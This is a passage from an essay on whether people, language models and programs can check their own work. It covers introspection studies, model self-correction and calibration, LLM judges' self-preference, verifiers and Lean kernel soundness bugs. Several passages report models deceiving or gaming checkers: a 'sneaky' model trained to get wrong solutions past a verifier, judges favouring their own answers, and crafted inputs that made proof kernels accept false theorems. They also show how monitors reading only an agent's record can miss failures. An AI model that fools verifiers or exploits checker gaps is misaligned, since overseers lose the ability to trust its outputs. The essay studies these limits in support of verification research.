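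A program that examines its own code has the same advantage over someone who sees only its choices. But it would also have to establish what its internal symbols stand for, because a variable named "chance of winning" may not represent the chance of winning. If program B finds that it has always protected friends at the expense of the truth, it cannot tell from this record alone whether it values loyalty more than honesty or has repeatedly been less honest than its own values require.

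## How well do people and language models check themselves?

An experimenter can check people's explanations of a choice by secretly controlling what influences it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and to explain their choice. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead give reasons that sound plausible.

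In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested instead that shoppers may have looked from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, they were right to deny that they were thinking about position. A 2005 experiment avoids this difficulty. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two faces was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and often explained a choice they had not made. But the way people examine themselves makes a large difference. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, people noticed 80% of the swaps if an interviewer had first helped them describe how they chose.

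People also tend to miss their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked students to compare themselves with their peers, then told them that people tend to rate themselves too highly. About three-quarters of those who had rated themselves above average still said their ratings were accurate or too modest. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the 2002 studies with 969 people, who again rated themselves as less prone to bias than others. A typical group should, on average, rate itself the same as other people, so some of these ratings must be too favourable, but the studies do not show whose.

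### Self-rated and measured skill

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning compared students' test results with the students' own estimates. On tests of logic, grammar and humour, the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes.

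Critics reply that the same pattern would appear even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging their own performance. Suppose 100 people take a test and all guess that they are at the 60th percentile. On average, the bottom quarter will overestimate their rank by almost 50 points and the top quarter will underestimate theirs by almost 30, although all 100 know equally little about how they did. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analysed intelligence tests and self-ratings from 929 people with methods designed to avoid this problem, and found no sign of the effect. A 2021 study by Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths, with several thousand participants, did find that low scorers were worse at telling which of their answers were right.

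The dispute is about low scorers. In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses and found that, for people in general, self-rated and measured ability had an average correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

### Early tests of language models

Researchers can test a language model's self-assessment in a similar way, using an answer key that the model does not see. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, then received the question again with its own answer and had to label that answer true or false. The answers that the largest model rated more likely true than false were correct much more often than its answers overall. But models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging those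 of smaller models, perhaps because a model's mistakes are statements it already rates as plausible.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. They trained the largest model on trivia, then gave it pairs of new questions, one that it could usually answer and one that it could not. Guessing would pick the answerable question in 50% of pairs. The model gave that question the higher probability in 86% of trivia pairs but only 62% of school mathematics pairs.

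Checking an answer is only useful if the model can then improve it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but the paper showed that these came from using the answer key to stop a model once it was right. When the answer key was used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%.

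*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checks with those of sound external programs on 100 problems of each of four kinds: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, planning how to stack blocks, and the same planning task with its familiar words replaced by misleading ones. The table gives the percentage that GPT-4 solved.

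| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks and revises its answers | Program checks, GPT-4 learns only that it was wrong | Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Stacking blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The last column shows that little of GPT-4's improvement came from criticism. Most came from making several attempts and using a program to identify a correct answer.

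GPT-4 failed at graph colouring mainly because it rejected correct colourings. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it approved (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of all the colourings in the test, so a colouring it approved was less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Its checks did help with stacking blocks, where it rejected only 15% of correct plans. When the same problems were disguised with unfamiliar wording, it rejected 97% of correct plans, so its ability to check a plan depended heavily on familiar wording.

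### Models trained to check their work

Many newer models check their work without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues searched models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of questions with known answers. They measured how much accuracy improves if a model keeps trying until a checker approves its answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its approved answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, and close to zero for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. They were largest when the checker came from a different family of models. Checking helped most on mathematics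 and logic questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check adds little when a model has already checked its work while solving the problem. But they also found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

A model may also fail to correct a mistake that it is able to recognize. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either into a model's own answer or into the user's message. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the model's accuracy was lower when the error was its own. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. For example, a model with a blind spot of this size that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's would do so only 28% of the time when the error was its own. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of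 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models could often correct the error but did not.

Tsui had planted most of these errors. When he presented models' real mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to detect the rest.

Training can improve this ability. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model tended to rate its mathematical proofs as correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They had trained the checker on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for both the quality of its proof and the accuracy of its own assessment, with weights of 0.76 and 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, a worthless proof with an accurate list of its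 flaws earned 0.24, and a worthless proof rated as perfect earned 0.

In the hardest tests, the final model wrote many proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best ones. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Some of the paper's other results are weaker evidence because Shao and colleagues' own checker graded them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

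The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model checks proofs internally, but it learned what counts as a good proof from mathematicians' scores. The same training may therefore work less well where experts disagree about what is correct.

### Failures of skill and limits of principle

A few lines of code can check a graph colouring, and a calculator can check most of the arithmetic in a school problem, so GPT-4's failures on such problems in 2023 and 2024 were not examples of the limits that Turing and Gödel discovered. Later models do much better at checking mathematics, so the word "yet" in Huang and colleagues' title was well chosen.

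The success of DeepSeekMath-V2 does not contradict the theorems, which allow a checker to be right about any finite set of problems. Experiments can estimate how often a particular model errs on problems like those in the test, but they cannot establish whether a general checking procedure exists.

Every such experiment also needs a way to identify right answers without relying on the model's own judgment. The best evidence about self-checking therefore comes from tasks where an external check was available. For tasks without one, a high score on other tasks is only indirect evidence.

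### Stated confidence

Instead of approving or rejecting an answer, a model can give the probability that it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions were almost impossible for anyone who hadn't been at the scene, such as what colour a kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. A model that guessed every answer and always gave 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

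One person with internet access and a minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, nearly equal to the best models. But Brier scores also depend on how many answers are right, and the person got only 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If the person had given every answer a 70.5% chance of being right, the score would have been about 0.208, so they must have been good at telling which answers were doubtful. However, one volunteer is not enough for a general comparison between people and models.

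Results vary a great deal between tasks. On proof problems, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, but by less than one point when the model was most confident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The models had average confidence of 74–82% but were right only 65–69% of the time. The paper also reports very poor results at high confidence, but those figures are hard to rely on because it gives the error rate as 15–32% in one place and as high as 66% in another.

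More recent models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents, carrying out several steps on their own. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%. We would expect about two errors at that average, but there were 21. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated on the same task, so not all current models are this overconfident.

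### Detecting an injected thought

Confidence in an answer is mostly a judgment about the world, whereas introspection would give a model information about its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can introspect. He identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that pattern to the model's activity while it was processing something else. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

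Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept, though Anthropic reported that this happened in only about 20% of trials, even with the best settings. In those trials, the model answered before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Lindsey warns that some details in the model's reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishments. The model may be right about the injection while inventing part of its description, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers invented reasons for their choice.

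A model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection, so trials without an injection are essential. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, uses a prompt stating that half the trials are such controls. But even perfect detection of injected concepts would not show that a model can tell whether its conclusions are true, just as a person can know exactly what they are thinking about and still be wrong about it.

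### Grading one's own answers

Essays and advice usually have no answer key, so developers often use language models to grade them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes earlier studies which found that the order or length of the answers can affect these judges' verdicts, and that the judges tend to prefer their own answers. The paper itself reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in either direction.

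Preferring one's own answers is not always a bias, because they may be better. Suppose a model gives its own essays an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's essays 7. If trusted graders also give them 8 and 7, there is no sign of bias. If the graders give both sets 7, the model has overrated its own essays by a point. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias by comparing a model's grades for its own answers with "gold judgments" of their quality.

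*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge unable to solve a hard problem may choose its own wrong answer simply because it cannot tell which answer is right. The paper therefore measures how often the judge also chooses a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

These corrections work less well for value judgments. If an essay argues that the nurse's colleague should tell their manager about the wrong dose, the gold judgments depend on whether the graders put honesty or loyalty first. Program A puts honesty first, so it would seem biased towards its own essays to graders who put loyalty first, but not to graders who share its ranking.

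### From judging outputs to producing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that how often a model makes errors in the first place is linked to how well its own probabilities separate valid statements from invalid ones.

They consider a *base model*, which has learned to imitate a large collection of text but has had no further training. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The base model then takes a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in that kind of text, and half are errors picked at random from E. It counts as approving a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. The theorem is:

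rate of wrong outputs ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the approved statements and their actual total frequency. It measures a kind of miscalibration, but a small δ is a much weaker requirement than calibration in Dawid's theorem.

Suppose there are 100 people, and every statement has the form "this person's birthday is on this date". With 365 possible dates, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The valid statements are equally common, but the model has learned only 80 of the birthdays. It gives the valid statement about each of those 80 people the correct probability of 1%, and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people.

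1. Each statement about those 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500. This is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects them all.
2. It therefore rejects 20% of the valid items on the test and approves none of the errors. Half the items are valid, so its error rate is 10%.
3. It gives a total probability of 80% to the statements it approves, and these do make up 80% of the valid statements, so δ is zero.
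4. The theorem implies that at least 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or about 19.7%, of its outputs are wrong.

The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, because the model guesses about 20 people and is almost always wrong.

The general proof covers both ways a model can fail the test. If the model approves an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes produce it. If the model rejects valid statements that are common in real text, a small δ means that the rejected statements together still get about as much probability as they should. But each rejected statement has a very low probability, and there are too few valid ones to account for most of the total, so the rest must go to errors.

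The theorem does not imply that every language model must produce falsehoods. If the model in the example answered "I don't know" instead of guessing, it would make no errors. δ would then be 20%, because that answer would be far more common in its outputs than in the training text, and the lower bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise abstains. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of a related bound, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, implies nothing once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the different facts are.

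The theorem also does not rule out a model catching its errors later. The "judge" in the theorem only compares a probability with a threshold, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 can reason about a finished proof and find a flaw it missed while writing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because of how tests are graded. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose scoring a right answer as one point, abstaining as zero, and a wrong answer as minus nine. A model would then gain on average by answering only if it were more than 90% likely to be right. But it can follow this rule only if its confidence is accurate. Under this scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 confident answers, about 83% of them right, would have lost an average of 0.7 points each.

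## Which outputs can be checked reliably, and how?

The programs that checked GPT-4's graph colourings only had to compare the colours at the two ends of each connection. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out such a checker, because it can ignore how GPT-4 produced the colouring and never has to judge arbitrary claims about programs. Other methods also become reliable by not trying to cover every output.

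### Checking one answer at a time

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it multiplies matrices correctly. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan observed that users can often settle for less. Someone who has run a program on one input mainly wants to know whether that one answer is right. Blum and Kannan's *program checker* takes a program, an input and the program's answer, and may run the program on other inputs too. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

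- If the program is correct on every input, the checker approves the answer.
- If the answer to this input is wrong, the checker reports a fault.

If the answer is right but the program fails on some other input, the checker may do either.

One of their checkers tests a program that decides whether two graphs are *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the program outputs that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin hidden from the program, shuffles the labels of G on heads or of H on tails, and runs the program to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program will output "yes" after every head and "no" after every tail. If they are isomorphic, the program can't distinguish a shuffled G from a shuffled H, so it can match the coin only by luck, half of the time.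 After twenty rounds, the chance of missing a wrong answer is about one in a million.

Most of this check is internal, since the program being checked does the difficult computation and the checker adds only coin tosses and shuffling. Roxanne also used her fuel gauge to check its own readings, but her test would have passed even if the gauge were wrong.

### Freivalds's test

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks matrix multiplication without rerunning the program. For example, the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, have the product [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a faulty program might return C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

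The checker picks a vector r whose entries are randomly 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two always agree. There are four possible vectors here:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
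| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

A single trial misses the error half the time. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The same bound holds for any wrong product of any size. Suppose C has an error in column j of some row. With the other entries of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in that row by the size of the error. The gap cannot be zero both times, so at least half of all vectors expose the error. Casting out nines has no such guarantee. It is a fixed test that misses every swap of two digits, and repeating it does not help.

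The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty trials of the test take at most 60 million.

The guarantee assumes that the arithmetic is exact and that whoever supplied the product could not predict the random vectors. Someone who knew that the checker would use only (1, 0) could hide any error in the second column. The test also does not check whether AB is the product the user needed. Multiplying the same matrices in the other order gives [[23, 34], [31, 46]], and if an engineer wanted that result but correctly computed AB instead, the test would still pass.

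### Answers that come with evidence

A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer with a *witness*, which is evidence that a simple program can check. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two who dislike each other share a table. This is the same problem as colouring a graph with two colours. If a seating exists, the algorithm returns it, and the checker compares it with the list of dislikes.

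If no seating exists, the algorithm returns a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom dislikes the next. For example, Ann dislikes Ben, Ben dislikes Cara, Cara dislikes Dev, Dev dislikes Eve, and Eve dislikes Ann. Neighbours in the ring have to sit at different tables, so if Ann is at the first table, Ben must be at the second, Cara at the first, Dev at the second and Eve at the first. That puts Eve at the same table as Ann, whom she dislikes. The checker only has to confirm that all five dislikes are on the list and that the ring has an odd number of guests.

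This checker is sound whatever produced the answer, and it does not depend on chance. It can also approve every correct answer, because a graph that cannot be coloured with two colours always contains an odd ring. The host has to trust the checker, but not the algorithm that found the seating. But if the host forgot to list a dislike, the checker may approve a seating that puts two guests who dislike each other together.

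With three tables, a seating is still easy to check, but nobody knows a kind of short witness that covers every case where no seating exists. For programs, a complete record of a run proves that a program halts, but no kind of checkable witness covers every program that runs forever. If one did, an algorithm could run any program while trying all possible witnesses in turn, until either the program halted or a witness turned up. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

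### Models trained to prove their answers

Noga Amit and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed program, the verifier, that the answer is right. The proof may be a single message or an exchange in which the verifier sends the model random questions.

One task whose answers can be checked is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, a model could answer 18 and supply the numbers 4 and −5 as proof. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model had answered 9, it could not have supplied a proof, because adding or subtracting whole multiples of 252 and 198 always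 gives a multiple of 18.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the model. It can imitate records of successful exchanges with the verifier, or it can make its own attempts and learn from those that the verifier accepts.

The verifier rejects wrong answers whatever the input and whichever model produced them, apart from a small chance of error when it uses random questions. The model's success rate is only an average over inputs like those in training. A user who gets an answer without a valid proof should treat it as "don't know", even though the answer may be correct.

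Later work extended the idea to solutions written in ordinary language. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained the verifier as well, using school mathematics problems. They rewarded one model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. This training makes a verifier harder to fool, but does not guarantee that it is sound.

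Models that write proofs in a formal language can keep a fixed verifier and still work on most of mathematics. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) discusses the largest example so far. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model and stated that the proof assistant Lean had verified 162 of them.

### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small part of it, the *kernel*, checks every step against fixed rules. In Lean, a proof is an expression and the statement it proves is the expression's type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the expression has that type.

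The method used to find a proof can be unreliable, as long as a correct program checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users do not need to trust *tactics*, which are programs that build proofs automatically, because tactics have to produce a proof in the language of the kernel, the program that checks proofs. If a language model writes 99 invalid proofs and one valid one, a correct kernel rejects the 99 invalid ones.

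Even a correct kernel is incomplete, since it cannot verify a true statement that has no proof. It may also fail to verify a valid proof, because Lean's type checking can run forever on some inputs and parts of the kernel stop at a time or depth limit.

The kernel establishes that a statement follows from certain axioms and definitions. To conclude that the statement is true, one must also assume something about the axioms. How much depends on the statement, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains. For a claim that a program never enters a harmful state, it is enough to assume that the axioms are consistent. If a theory proved this claim but the program entered a harmful state at step 1,000, the theory could also prove by calculation that it did, so the theory would be inconsistent.

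A consistent system can prove that a program halts when it never does. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The extended system then proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt, even though it never will. To trust a system's proofs that programs halt, we need a reflection principle for such claims, which states that if the system proves a program halts, then it does.

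### Verifying the kernel

A kernel is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. In 2006 John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, used HOL Light to try to prove its own kernel of about 400 lines correct. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two slightly different results. He used the full logic to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists. He also added an axiom that a much larger infinite set exists, and used this stronger logic to prove the consistency of the full one.

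Harrison verified a detailed model of HOL Light's kernel rather than its code, and left out the rules for introducing new definitions. In 2022 the Candle project produced a version of HOL Light that is proved sound down to the machine code. That proof also relies on an assumption about sets that the logic cannot prove.

Lean's logic needs a stronger assumption. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved the consistency of the version then in use from standard set theory plus any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below with the usual operations on sets, and standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that they exist. Lean 4, the current version, has a more complicated kernel, which introduced some soundness bugs and meant that the 2019 proof no longer applied directly.

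*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. The proof that the checker follows Lean's rules is much less complete than the checker itself. Carneiro proves some basic facts, such as that replacing a variable with an expression of the right type preserves types. The full proof requires that each expression have essentially only one type. He lists this claim as a conjecture because his earlier proof of it contains an error, though the consistency result does not depend on it.

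He had also worked out little of the theory for *inductive types*, which Lean users define to represent things like lists and trees. One of the bugs people found in 2026 was in how the kernel handles these types.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved it.

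On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it. The Lean developer Leonardo de Moura explains what happened in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

An inductive type can be nested, like a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. Lean's kernel handles a nested type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If none of the data stored in the original type used a given parameter, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A badly formed expression there could lead to a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, so exploiting the bug required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

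On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers submitted a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), dated the same day, confirms that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. The bug also worked against comparator, the tool that the Lean project recommends for checking proofs from people who may be trying to cheat.

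DeMillo and Lipton write that nanoda failed because it shared Lean's blind spots. According to De Moura, nanoda did check the part that Lean missed, but the old version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. The disproof exploited both bugs. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if both kernels are up to date. Carneiro's checker did have the same bug as Lean, because he had adapted its handling of inductive types from the official kernel.

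DeMillo and Lipton's explanation fits a later bug better. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a fault in how the kernel decided whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. A second kernel is most useful when its programmers have not copied the first, but they can still make the same mistake when implementing the same complicated rules.

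### What else a proof depends on

The Collatz bug was one of several that year. A week earlier, the developers had fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, including the fault that also affected nanoda. The developers fixed all three. Each requires deliberately constructed input, so they mainly endanger people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

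One of the three came from a shortcut in comparing expressions. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition is sound but incomplete. It might confirm that X equals Y and that Y equals Z, but fail to confirm that X equals Z. To save time, the kernel grouped together expressions it had already found equal, so after the first two comparisons it would also confirm the third. The result of the same comparison could therefore change during a proof, and a crafted input used this inconsistency to derive False. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has compared directly.

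Another flaw was in how Lean manages memory, not in its checking rules. Lean counts how many references a program holds to each piece of data, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow and corrupt the data. The developers also stopped supporting older versions of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because its bugs could make Lean accept false results. Trusting a kernel therefore also requires trusting the software that runs it.

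The security company Trail of Bits found another example with help from GPT-5.6. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The proof exploited a problem in a function that extracts part of a piece of text, and the company stresses that the kernel's rules were not at fault.

Users can enlarge the trusted base by choosing *native evaluation*, which runs a calculation as compiled code and trusts the result. If a compiler bug made 347 × 28 come out as 9,761, Lean could prove that false equation and then anything else. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to detect native evaluation by listing the axioms a proof uses, where it appears as an extra axiom.

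None of this shows that the proofs people normally write in Lean are wrong. The developers can fix a bug and rerun old proofs, and any that relied on the bug will fail. Mathematicians who find a mistake in a common way of reasoning can't recheck every published paper as quickly. But a check in Lean is only as reliable as the version of the kernel that ran it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined a set of formal proofs that specified Lean 4.32.0, which came before all of these fixes. Those proofs may well be valid, but they should be rechecked with the repaired kernel and an up-to-date independent one.

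### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and forgets to require positive numbers, the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI model could disprove this version of the theorem, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof.

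Definitions can cause the same problem less visibly. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who doesn't know this may misread a theorem about n − 5. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) makes a similar point about a proof assistant whose definition of multiplication does not describe multiplication. A valid proof that uses such a definition would not establish the intended theorem.

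A program's specification can also leave out a requirement that seemed obvious. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a kernel could confirm this. Once someone notices the problem, the author can rule out this program by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

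DeMillo and Lipton consider this a fundamental weakness of formal proof. They cite Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame the result is 0, and for a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it is 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI models to make similar mistakes when they translate open problems into Lean and to produce flawless proofs of the wrong statements.

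They are right that a kernel cannot prevent this. But a person checking a formal proof has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are often far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while its proof takes hundreds of pages. The advantage is smaller in frontier research, where one statement may depend on many new definitions. People can test those definitions on familiar cases, as Euler's formula was tested on the picture frame, but such tests find only the problems someone thinks to look for.

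Specifications are even harder to write when people disagree about what a program should do. Program A's designers might prove that it always puts honesty first, and Program B's designers could accept the proof and still think A gives bad advice.

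## Does a checker outside the system escape the problem?

A bibliography entry can list authors, a title, a journal and a year for a paper that doesn't exist. Someone who reads only the citing paper can't tell, because its text would be the same if the cited work existed. A literature search quickly shows whether it does. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that some checks need outside information.

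Li and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose two situations leave a system with exactly the same internal record but require opposite verdicts. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, and neither does unlimited computing power, because the record does not contain the answer. For example, a coding agent may update a service through an alias. If the alias could lead to the wrong service, and that service would send back the same responses, the agent's record cannot show which one it updated. Checking the service's authenticated identity would reveal this. They stress that the result applies to a real system only if someone shows that two such situations can occur there.

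An outside checker can help when a system's own evidence is circular, but it cannot solve the halting problem. A program's text and input already determine whether it halts, so the checker has no missing evidence to supply, and no algorithm can decide every case.

### System and checker as one program

If a company runs a language model on one computer and another supplier's checker on a second, a single program could do the same job as both machines by running the model, passing each output to the checker and printing the verdict. Rice's theorem limits that program like any other.

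Li and colleagues prove a version of this for systems with goals. For any program P, they construct a system that simulates P step by step, pursues its assigned goal while P runs, and switches to a different goal if P halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether such systems will keep their goals forever would solve the halting problem. Using several verifiers and a program to coordinate them does not help, because the combination is still an algorithm. The paper states that the theorem does not cover checkers that may abstain, and that a checker can always find out what one of these systems does in its first million steps by simulating those steps.

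An outside checker may still settle particular cases that the system cannot. For example, people who trust Panigrahy and Sharan's accurate checker can settle cases that it cannot. But if the outside checker is also an algorithm, the two together will fail on some other program.

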